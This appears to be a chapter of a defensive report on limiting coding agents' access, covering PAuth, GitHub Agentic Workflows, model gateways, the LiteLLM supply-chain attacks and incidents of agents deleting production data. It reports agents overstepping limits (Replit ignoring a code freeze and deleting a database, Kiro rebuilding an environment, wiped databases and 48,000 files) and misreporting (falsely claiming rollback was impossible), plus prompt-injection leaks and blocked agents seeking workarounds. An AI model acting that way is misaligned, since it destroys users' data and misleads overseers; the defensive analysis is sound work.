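A team can narrow a credential only as far as the service's scopes allow. Many services use OAuth, the standard way for a user to let another program act on their behalf. An OAuth scope usually names a type of operation, so permission for one payment covers all payments, as in the banking example from *Beyond OAuth*. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of that paper, uses the example of Alice, who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob.

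The bank could offer finer scopes, such as separate ones for small and large transfers. But the number of scopes grows exponentially with the number of details they must distinguish, and no fixed scope can cover an amount that depends on an earlier result. Newer OAuth extensions let a permission include an exact amount and recipient, but they require every value in advance, so a task with several dependent steps would need a confirmation for each call.

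PAuth instead works out the permission from the task:

1. Alice signs the text of her request, so the agent can't change it.
2. The bank receives the signed text, and a language model there translates it into simple code. The model has no access to web pages or other outside data, so hostile text in them can't influence the translation.
3. An ordinary program uses this code, without running it, to determine which calls the bank should expect. Here it expects one transfer of $100 from Alice to Bob.
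4. When the agent makes a call, the bank compares it with the expected one. If the amount or the recipient differs, the bank asks Alice about that exact transfer.

When the amount depends on an earlier response, such as Alice's credit card balance, the card company signs the balance it returns. The agent passes the signed balance to the bank but can't alter it. The bank checks the signature, does the division itself and accepts only the result.

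Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, Slack, office work, travel and shopping. They also made 634 calls that the tasks didn't require, such as payments to the wrong recipient, and PAuth stopped all of them. It let all 100 tasks run without questions when their descriptions were complete, but only 71 with their original wording. The other 29 descriptions left out something the services needed, such as the time of a booking, or told the agent to look it up elsewhere. The translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model and the type of task.

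These results are less conclusive than they look because Sharma and colleagues rewrote the incomplete descriptions themselves, and an exact comparison will always catch a call that differs from a correct rule. "Stopped" also means that the service asked the user, who could still approve a harmful call. That question is much easier to judge than most approval prompts because it names the amount and the recipient. If the model mistranslates a task, the service will probably ask an unnecessary question, since a wrong rule would rarely match a harmful call.

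PAuth would help little with bug fixes, because nobody can specify the edit in advance. It treats any value that a model has to produce as unknown, so it would prompt the user about every edit. It could work better for the few operations around the code that can be specified exactly, such as deploying a named version or deleting a named volume.

The services would also have to adopt PAuth, and each one would see the full text of the user's request. For services that don't adopt it, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth token and makes the comparison before it forwards a call. El Helou (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, calls for more research on how to match broader scopes to a task.

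### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows isolates credentials and delays writes. The open-source tool runs coding agents in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. A team describes a job in plain English, such as sorting new issues or writing missing tests, and a compiler turns the description into a standard workflow. GitHub made the tool generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

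In an ordinary GitHub Actions job, every program can see the credentials in environment variables and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, explains that an agent with shell access could follow instructions in hostile text, find a token, and upload it or hide it in a public comment. GitHub therefore set out to give agents no secrets.

The agent runs in its own container, and its connections to the outside go through three trusted components:

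- **The firewall** allows connections only to listed addresses.
- **The MCP gateway** starts each MCP server in a separate container and holds the servers' credentials. The agent can read issues and code through GitHub's own MCP server but can't change anything with it.
- **The API proxy** holds the key for the model provider. The agent sends its model requests to the proxy, which forwards them with the key.

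Each component also keeps a log, so a team can later see which addresses the agent contacted, which tools it called and when it used the model.

Coding agents need compilers and other tools, so GitHub lets the agent use those installed on the host machine, although an empty container would be safer. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, most of the host files visible to the agent are read-only, but the agent can read and write in the home and temporary folders. Teams should therefore avoid leaving credentials in those folders during earlier steps of the job. GitHub also offers small virtual machines for teams that want a stronger boundary than a container.

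GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft last updated on 1 October, slightly loosens the written rule about secrets. It allows the agent to reach tokens with read access but requires tokens that can write to stay in later jobs.

### From a requested change to a real one

Suppose a nightly agent updates a project's documentation and wants to open a pull request.

1. The agent calls a tool for creating pull requests. The program behind the tool checks the form of the request and adds it to a file. It has no access to GitHub's API, so nothing changes in the repository.
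2. When the agent exits, the workflow stores the file and passes it to a detection job. A second AI agent there examines the requests, the code changes and the original task for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. This agent can't write to the repository either. If it finds a threat, the workflow normally stops.
3. A separate write job applies fixed filters. It checks the form and number of the requests, removes links to addresses that aren't on the team's list, and confirms that the agent may write to the target repository.
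4. The write job opens the pull request, using a token that the agent never had.

Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences for coding agents rely on a model's judgement. In this design, only the detection job does. If that job misses an attack but the team has enabled only pull requests, the agent still can't delete the repository, because no later job will carry out a deletion.

GitHub gives an example limit of three pull requests per run. If someone tricks an agent into flooding the project with pull requests, the tool should reject the fourth. If more than three reach the write job anyway, the job rejects all of them under the current specification, rather than opening the first three. An agent can still submit three harmful pull requests, because the limit only restricts their number. GitHub acknowledges in its specification that plausible but inappropriate content may get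 through within the limits, so someone has to review the code before merging it.

Delaying writes also prevents the agent from rewording a refused write and resubmitting it in the same run, because the agent has already exited when the detection job makes its decision. In Boundary-Bench, blocked agents rarely gave up and often put a lot of effort into workarounds.

The disadvantage is that the agent can't see the results of its own writes. GitHub handles simple cases with placeholders. For example, an agent can refer to an issue that doesn't exist yet, and the write job fills in the number later. Placeholders wouldn't work for a database repair in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. That repair needs live access, so the team has to rely on a narrow credential and approval for the dangerous steps.

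### Changes since March 2026

GitHub has since narrowed the write credentials. From July, a team can give each type of write its own token, so the job that posts comments doesn't need permission to start other workflows. GitHub also removed many write jobs' permission to read the repository's code, which they had never needed.

Agents can now request more kinds of change, though. GitHub added requests to merge pull requests in April, to approve workflow runs in August, and to create and update issues in Linear, a project-tracking service, in September. Review before merging is the main reason pull requests are safe to automate, so the merge option matters most. The specification includes conditions for merges, such as passing checks, reviews and limits on which files may change. A team that enables merging should make a person's review one of those conditions.

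A version from May also covers workflows in which a failed detection check produces a warning instead of stopping everything. Changes that people can review go ahead with a warning label, and an update to an existing pull request becomes a new pull request. Types of change that nobody could review in time are blocked.

### What a deceived agent can still do

The protections depend on the configuration. In strict mode, the default, a workflow that gives the agent write permission won't compile. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If a team adds a job that publishes the agent's output, that output bypasses the filters.

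An agent without write tokens may still leak private data it can read by including the data in a comment it is allowed to post. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported in July that a hostile issue in a public repository could make a workflow disclose private data. The specification has listed leaks from private to public places as a separate threat since 29 September. By default, a workflow with private data can't write to public places, and strict mode rejects attempts to turn this protection off. Limiting which repositories the agent can read would also help.

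The API proxy hides the model key from code in the agent's container but still lets that code use the model. GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to authenticate callers inside the container. For example, if the agent runs a project's tests and they load a malicious package, that package can send its own requests through the proxy. The package can't read the key, so it can't use the key elsewhere or after the container stops. But while the container runs, the package can use the model at the team's expense, and the provider can't tell its requests from the agent's. Preventing this would require separating the agent from the code it runs or limiting how much the whole container can spend.

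## Model calls sent straight to an inference server or through a gateway

Every coding agent needs a model, so even minimal permissions include a way to reach an inference server. The route determines what else the agent can do with that connection. Hosted providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their inference servers behind an API that checks a key and meters each call. Many companies also run open-weight models on their own GPUs, using programs such as Ollama or vLLM, and their agents may connect directly to the server. The alternative is a gateway, a service between agents and models that checks, forwards and records each model call. GitHub's API proxy, which keeps the model key out of the agent's container, is a simple example.

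### One call by each route

Suppose a company runs an open-weight model on a GPU server in its own network, and an agent is fixing a failing test. The harness has just collected the error message and needs the model's next reply.

On the direct route, the harness sends the conversation to the server address in its settings. The server queues the request, runs the model and returns the reply. In the simplest set-up, the server does not authenticate callers, so other programs can use the same connection, including any shell command the agent runs and any code the tests start. The agent's authority therefore includes everything the server will do for any program that can reach it. If nothing else restricts the network, that authority also extends to the rest of the GPU cluster, such as the job scheduler, the storage that holds the model files and other teams' servers.

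On the other route, the harness sends the same request to the gateway, with a key that works only there. The gateway then takes these steps:

1. It looks up the key to see which developer, team or agent is calling.
2. It checks that this caller may use the requested model.
3. It checks the caller's remaining budget and rate limit.
4. It replaces the caller's key with the upstream credential, the one that the provider or inference server accepts.
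5. It forwards the request, translating it if the server expects another format, and returns the reply.
6. It records the caller, the model, the number of tokens and the cost.

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway. It gives programs one interface to more than 100 model providers and can hold a key for each, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*. In February 2026, LiteLLM's checks blocked calls to a new Anthropic model for about three hours, even calls made with keys that covered every Anthropic model, because the gateway's list of models was out of date, according to the project's incident reports. Developers also run Claude Code through LiteLLM, sometimes to reach Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service.

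### What the direct route leaves open

The inference server often can't distinguish between callers, because it receives a network address and 40 subagents on one machine share the same address. Some servers can require a key, but if every agent has the same key, it shows only that the caller belongs to the company.

Some servers also accept administrative requests on the port that serves the model. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports that anyone who can connect to an exposed Ollama server can download new models, create models with their own built-in instructions or delete existing ones. A researcher tested this by deleting a model from an exposed server, which required no username or password. For a company with many coding agents, replacing a model could be worse than deleting it, because every agent that used the model would receive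 replies from whatever the attacker had installed.

GPUs are also easy to overload. A server can process only a limited number of conversations at once, and the rest wait in a queue. An agent that starts dozens of subagents, or retries a failing step in a loop, can slow down everyone else's work without doing anything malicious. If the server doesn't record who called it, the people who run it may not be able to tell which agent was responsible. Without that record, it is also hard to investigate a leak or notice that a stranger has been using the model.

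The last risk is a flaw in the server software. An inference server handles complicated input and runs on an expensive machine that may also hold model files and cloud credentials. If a flaw lets callers run code on that machine, someone who was only allowed to query the model can take control of the host. A gateway helps by reducing the number of programs that can reach the server and by refusing administrative requests. It helps less when an ordinary-looking model request triggers the flaw, because the gateway is designed to forward such requests.

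### What internet scans have found

Most evidence about these risks comes from scans of the public internet. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for Ollama servers in September 2025 and found 1,139. It concluded that many organisations and individuals expose such servers, often without realising the implications. Insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated the search in April 2026 and found more than 25,000, of which about 7,600 were in the EU.

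The true growth was probably smaller than these counts suggest, because Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama in the meantime. However, insecurestack doubts that this explains a 22-fold increase. The counts also reveal little about what the servers are used for. Some of the EU servers ran very small models, including one with 135 million parameters, so they may well have been hobby projects or forgotten tests.

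These scans cover servers in general and weren't designed to find the ones coding agents use. They also measure exposure to the whole internet, which is a different problem from an agent having too much access inside a company. However, the administrative functions are the same in both cases, and a firewall that blocks connections from the internet doesn't limit an agent already behind it.

In February 2026, the cloud security company Wiz checked 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach over the internet. Expert Insights reports that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key, which appears throughout LiteLLM's documentation, and that 191 of those required no authentication. Exposing a gateway can do more damage than exposing an Ollama server, because the gateway may hold keys to paid services.

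Wiz also set up decoy systems, and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that intruders used them to mine cryptocurrency and tried to extract credentials from running AI systems. Stolen model access is valuable because criminals can run AI services on a victim's cloud account and leave the victim with the bill, which security researchers call "LLMjacking".

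### What a $50 cap does

A budget limits the cost of a stolen key or a stuck agent. Suppose a main agent starts 40 subagents to work through a backlog of failing tests. Each subagent makes 30 model calls a minute, each call uses 20,000 tokens, and the assumed price is a flat $3 per million tokens.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a minute | 40 × 30 | 1,200 |
| Tokens a minute | 1,200 × 20,000 | 24 million |
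| Cost a minute | 24 × $3 | $72 |
| Time to reach a $50 cap | 50 ÷ 72 × 60 seconds | about 42 seconds |

Without a cap, an hour of this would cost $4,320. With one, the gateway refuses further calls after about 833 of them.

The final bill would slightly exceed the $50 cap if the gateway added each call's cost only after the reply was complete. Each call costs 6 cents, so if every subagent had one call in progress when the total reached the cap, the excess would be at most about $2.40.

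The error can be larger when a company runs several copies of the gateway to handle more traffic. If four copies each kept their own total, the subagents could spend up to $200 before all four refused them, so the copies need a shared count. This seems to have been a practical problem for LiteLLM, whose *v1.84.0* release lists budget accuracy across several copies as one of its two main improvements.

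If each of the 40 subagents had its own key with a $50 cap, each would spend $1.80 a minute and run for almost 28 minutes, and together they could spend $2,000. To limit the whole job, a team needs one budget that covers every key the job uses. LiteLLM v1.100.0 added budgets for access groups, in addition to those for individual callers.

Real prices differ for input, output and cached input. Caching matters a great deal for coding agents because they resend most of the conversation with every call. For six days in July 2026, a fault in LiteLLM broke this caching for Claude Code sessions that ran through part of Bedrock. For customers who reported the problem, the cached share of input fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The replies were still correct, so the only symptoms were the bill and the cache figures. With a similar fault,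 the example would reach its cap in 14 to 21 seconds instead of 42.

A rate limit slows spending but, without a cap, doesn't stop it. If the gateway allowed the whole group only 300 calls a minute, the cost would fall to $18 a minute and the $50 would last almost three minutes, giving someone more time to notice. On a company's own GPUs, a rate limit is more useful than a cap. The company isn't billed for each call, but the 40 subagents would send the server 400,000 tokens a second, which could easily crowd out everyone else.

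Reaching a cap can cause trouble because it may stop an agent partway through a task. Half-finished source edits are easy to discard, but a half-finished database change may be hard to reverse, so a job that changes a database should have enough budget to finish or a way to undo its work.

### When the gateway can enforce its limits

A gateway limits an agent only if the agent can't bypass it. Configuring the harness to use the gateway doesn't prevent this, because a shell command can connect to a different address. For a server on the company's own network, the usual solution is a firewall rule that accepts connections only from the gateway. The rule should also cover the server's administrative ports and the rest of the GPU cluster.

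The company can't change a hosted provider's firewall, but it can block the provider's address from the agent's sandbox or keep provider keys out of the agent's reach. Either is enough in principle, but both are worth doing, because an agent with an open network and a single forgotten key could bypass the $50 cap.

Some developers also have accounts on the GPU machines to maintain them. An agent running with such a developer's access could log in to a machine and reach the inference server from there, bypassing the firewall that protects its port. Preventing this requires keeping those logins away from the agent.

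A model gateway controls only model calls, even if nobody can bypass it. The resulting tool calls run on the developer's machine or on another service. In the PocketOS deletion, a gateway could have recorded the model output that called for deleting the volume, but the deletion request went straight from the developer's machine to Railway. LiteLLM also offers an MCP gateway that can check the tool calls passing through it, but it doesn't affect what the agent does in a shell.

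### The case against collecting keys in one place

The main objection to a gateway is that it holds many valuable keys. An attacker who breaks into it may get the credentials for every provider the company uses, along with a record of what the company's agents have sent. If 50 developers instead each keep a provider key on their own laptop, an attacker who breaks into one laptop gets only one key.

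This objection is more than theoretical because gateways have flaws of their own. In LiteLLM versions before 1.84.0, a flaw let callers skip authentication because the gateway failed to distinguish valid tokens from invalid ones under some conditions. In October 2026, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) advised users to install a patch immediately.

Gateway logs can also expose secrets. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that one type of custom check could cause the gateway to copy callers' API keys into its spending logs in plain text, where administrators could read them. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) says LiteLLM had also seen Claude Code put a user's GitHub token into a response, so a gateway that stored full responses would have stored the token. A team can reduce this risk by logging only the caller,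 model, token count and cost by default, but it then has less information when it investigates a misbehaving agent.

### The March 2026 compromise

The best-known case against gateways is an attack on LiteLLM, which is both a gateway and a Python library that many other programs use to call models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

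In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses in the system that built its releases. The system installed a vulnerability scanner called Trivy without fixing the version, so the attackers got in through a copy that had been tampered with. All the build steps shared one environment, which also contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The scanner only had to read code, but it could also read those credentials. A coding agent on a developer's laptop has the same kind of ambient authority.

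Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites a count of 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in 46 minutes. The same analysis found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no version restriction that would have excluded the malicious versions. Downloads overstate the number of victims because automated builds install the same package repeatedly.

Much larger estimates appeared in August. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) examined a 153 GB archive of stolen data with 433,909 files and matched 118,829 captures from automated build machines to 2,488 company domains. Another security firm, CloudSEK, reported more than 2,500 affected organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* quotes CloudSEK's warning that its figures describe reconstructed exposure and don't prove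 that every listed organisation was compromised. The 434,000 figure also looks like a count of the archive's files, so the number of pipelines was probably lower.

Most of the exposure in the August totals seems to have come through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) had data in the archive from before 24 March, the day the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. The other 103 organisations' data first appeared on the day of the LiteLLM attack. More than 103 may have been exposed through LiteLLM, because some of the 2,085 may have installed it as well.

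The March attack is also weaker evidence against gateways than it first appears. LiteLLM says customers who ran the gateway from its official Docker image were unaffected, because that image pinned the versions of its components. The attack put at risk people who had installed the Python package without pinning its version, including some who had never chosen to use LiteLLM. SOCRadar lists OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, among the programs that could install the package as a dependency. A developer could therefore have had their keys stolen while calling a provider directly.

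### The second compromise, in October

The October attack supports the objection better. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system published another malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to an internal service that let coding agents open pull requests. In May, someone at the company had accidentally put the service's master key in a public repository. The team removed the file but never revoked the key.

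An attacker used the key on 10 October and took the GitHub token that the agents' service relied on. The service needed to open pull requests, but the token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens and redirected the release system to a malicious copy of the code.

LiteLLM's usual approval gate might have stopped the release. It requires a special account on a physical device in the company's office to approve each release. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start this release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang add that the owner's token could have switched the rule off anyway.

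| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official public Docker images | Unaffected | Affected for about two and a half hours |
| Downloads | 46,996 | About 49,000 |
| How the attackers got in | A tampered scanner read the publishing credentials | An exposed key that nobody had revoked |

This time the attackers went after the credentials a gateway stores. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) says the malware queried the gateway's database, where LiteLLM keeps its upstream provider keys. The attackers had also looked mainly for model provider keys in LiteLLM's internal systems. Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026) reports that within about four and a half hours of the release, someone was testing stolen Amazon credentials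 to see which AI models the credentials could reach. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

The malware also looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, so developers who kept their keys on their own machines weren't safe either. But an infected laptop would usually have exposed one person's access, while an infected gateway could have exposed the whole company's.

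### Which remedies would have helped

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, separated the steps of its build system and moved towards short-lived credentials for publishing. It also began signing its Docker images so that users could check where an image came from. The signatures didn't protect users in the October attack, because a signature only shows that a release came through the official process, and the attacker used the company's own system to build and sign the malicious version. Since November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, which removes one thing an attacker could steal but wouldn't have prevented the October release.

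Checking the source of the code might have worked better. The build records for the October image listed a repository whose name differed from the real one by one hyphen. An automated comparison would have caught that, although probably few users had one.

Pinning the version is the simplest defence for a team that runs a gateway. LiteLLM's *Release Cycle* recommends using a specific stable release in production. In October, tags such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious image for more than two hours. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version and didn't upgrade was safe.

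A team should also wait before installing a new release. PyPI blocked the malicious packages within two hours in both attacks, and the October images were gone within three, so a one-day delay would have avoided them all. But waiting is risky when the new release fixes a serious flaw. LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can use a public fix to find the flaw it repairs before users have time to upgrade. It offers a private registry that provides fixes for the most severe flaws before they become public. A team without access to it has to decide case by case, and will usually want to exempt urgent security fixes from the delay.

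Other measures limit what a thief can get from a gateway that has already been compromised:

- **Fewer keys.** A gateway for one team needs only that team's providers. Separate gateways for testing and production keep a breach of one from exposing the other.
- **Limits at the provider.** If the provider also enforces a spending cap on the upstream key, the cap still applies when someone steals the key and uses it elsewhere.
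- **Restricted connections.** A gateway has to reach model providers, its own database and little else. In March, a network rule to that effect would have blocked the malware's connection to the look-alike domain.
- **A private administration page.** Administrators can reach it through the company's network, and the default master key should never survive installation.
- **Prompt revocation.** Deleting an exposed key from a file leaves every copy working. LiteLLM's master key remained valid for more than four months after the company had noticed the leak.

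Connections are much easier to restrict on a gateway than on a developer's laptop or a build machine, which need to download packages from many places. For that reason, keys are easier to protect on one gateway than on many separate machines.

### Which route to choose

These scans and incidents show that both routes fail in practice, but none of them compares similar teams that used different routes, so they can't show which route leads to fewer losses. The choice depends mainly on what the agent would otherwise connect to.

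There is a strong case for a company to put a proxy or gateway in front of its own inference server. A server that doesn't identify its callers and lets any of them delete a model gives a coding agent far more authority than the agent needs. A small proxy that checks a separate key for each agent, forwards only inference requests and keeps a log would remove most of the excess. It would also have fewer components to attack than a gateway product with a hundred providers and an MCP service, which the company may not need.

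The case for a gateway is weaker for one developer who uses one hosted provider. The provider already identifies the caller, keeps its administrative functions separate from the model API and records usage. A key with a low spending limit gives most of the benefit of the $50 cap. A gateway would mainly keep the provider's key out of the agent's reach, but it would add a large piece of software and another set of credentials to manage.

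Larger teams gain more from a gateway, since they can give each agent its own budget and withdraw its access without disturbing the others. They may also want one for reliability. TechTrenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* still recommends a gateway after the October attack, because it can switch to another provider when the usual one returns errors. Anthropic had four periods of elevated errors in under two days that month. But gateways also fail. In September 2026, a memory fault in LiteLLM caused thousands of failed requests for one business customer over two days, while the customer's provider was also having trouble. A team that closes the direct route for security makes its agents depend on the gateway, so it should decide beforehand what the agents will do when the gateway is down. Reopening the direct route in an emergency would restore the access the gateway was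 meant to limit, probably when few people are watching.

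## Accidents and attacks involving agents with broad permissions

Case reports can show that an agent with broad permissions can cause a particular kind of harm, and often how. The frequency of such harm can't be estimated from them, because companies keep many incidents private and nobody counts the sessions without incidents.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how often AI agents cause security incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports that 65% of organisations in one survey had at least one security incident in a year because of AI agents. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes another survey, in which 95% of 600 security chiefs linked an agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident. Both figures count companies, so a firm with one trivial leak counts the same as a firm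 that lost its database. Neither survey was limited to coding agents, and a security vendor was involved in each. In the second survey, careless or accidental actions by people made up 43% of insider incidents on average, compared with 28% for AI and autonomous systems.

An accident is harm nobody intended, and an attack is harm someone used an agent to cause. The difference matters for prevention because a mistaken agent mostly uses whatever access is readily available, whereas an attacker will look for access that the limits fail to block.

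Some incidents in 2026 were neither clearly accidents nor clearly attacks. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal, including files that weren't public. In OpenAI's July incident, its agents compromised outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No outsider steered the agents in either case, but both incidents must have looked like break-ins to the organisations affected.

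### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent. The agent then deleted the app's production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

According to SaaStr, the development version and the live app shared a database, which Lemkin's team had never suspected. The agent ran its destructive commands after some queries returned no results. It later said it had panicked, but that explanation is no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's self-diagnosis.

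Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, which Fortune (2025) describes as a protective measure. It existed only as instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. He tried anyway and recovered the data. A developer who believed the agent might have given up on records that still existed, so it is worth checking the service itself to see what can be recovered.

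The company didn't dispute the cause. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

According to Replit's current documentation, its agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because when a developer publishes an app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the production one. If the agent removed a column, publishing deletes that column's data from production. Replit flags such changes and waits for approval, so the protection at that step depends on someone reading the warning.

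### Amazon's outage and the argument over its cause

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report that made this public. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment and rebuild it. Employees also described a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

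Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also told the press that the second incident hadn't affected a customer-facing cloud service.

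The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the Financial Times reported that Amazon's tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. Both therefore describe an agent using a person's excessive access. They differ on whether the agent's choice was also a cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment. But if the newspaper's sources are right, no person chose to delete it, and a more cautious agent might have repaired it in place.

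It also isn't clear why no approval gate stopped the change. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so either someone approved the deletion or someone had changed that setting. The newspaper's sources said the engineers in both incidents hadn't needed a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with simple user error, though peer review is also a reasonable remedy for user error.

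### A production database mistaken for a disposable one

On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal website. The developer had given the agent direct access to the database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, SecurityLab).

The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, and ran a command that compares two versions of that structure. For the comparison, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow database", which it empties and rebuilds from the project's recorded changes. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and rebuilt it from an outdated set of changes.

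All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the outdated changes didn't include them. Backups covered only part of the data, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Will Madden (2026), who leads the engineering team behind Prisma, blames database tools more than agents. He points out that Prisma wipes a shadow database without asking, and that its documentation can only warn developers not to give the shadow database the same address as their main one. Some hosted services make developers enter the shadow database's address by hand. Older tools also print the name of the setting that overrides a warning, and an agent trying to finish its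 task may use it. The new version of Prisma needs no shadow database, which prevents developers and agents from entering the wrong address for one.

Madden was promoting that version, but the argument is good, within limits. Removing a dangerous step protects every user, including those who never thought about permissions. However, the agent keeps its authority, and Madden accepts that no tool can stop a program that holds the production keys from connecting directly and running any command.

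Antipov puts more weight on the access, and lists isolation, a restricted database role and manual confirmation as the missing protections. Manual confirmation seems the least certain to have worked. The command `prisma migrate diff` sounds like a harmless comparison, and an approver would have had to notice that one of its arguments was the production address.

### The 48,000 files

The case reported in September 2026 is the least well documented of the four, because it rests on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. The agent was to copy the relevant files, test its repairs on the copies and leave the originals alone.

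Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding the test copy, which contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location. These pointed to the developer's live files, so when the agent deleted the old test copy, the deletion followed them and removed the live files too.

The clean-up deleted about 55,550 files, but only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted and the other 48,218 were live. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds, or more than 500 files a second, so a person watching the terminal would have had little chance to limit the damage. The deletion also destroyed the stored contents of the project's Git repository, leaving Git able to list the file names but not restore the files.

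Claude Code's undo feature wouldn't have helped. As Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes, it doesn't cover files that a shell command deletes.

Most people who replied to the post blamed the developer for having no remote copy. The lack of one made the loss hard to reverse but didn't cause it. The developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone, and the agent seems to have been trying to, but the junctions still led to them.

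A backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes an earlier case in which Alexey Grigorev had Claude Code manage two websites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description. Claude had advised against putting both sites on the same infrastructure. While the agent was removing duplicates, Grigorev gave it a file describing the whole set-up, and it used Terraform to destroy everything the file described, including a database with two and a half years of records and the snapshots he was relying on as backups.

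Amazon's support team restored the data in about a day. Grigorev has since added deletion protection and now runs destructive Terraform commands himself. He also plans to test database restores regularly.

### Cyera's collection of cases

The largest collection of such cases is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera. It draws on 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, with sources including the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and online discussions. Halamish and Tokarev used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, filter them for relevance and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system did harm without an outside attacker.

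Their largest category, "real-world damage", has 137 cases:

| Type of damage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Errors that went unnoticed, such as invented records | 23 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

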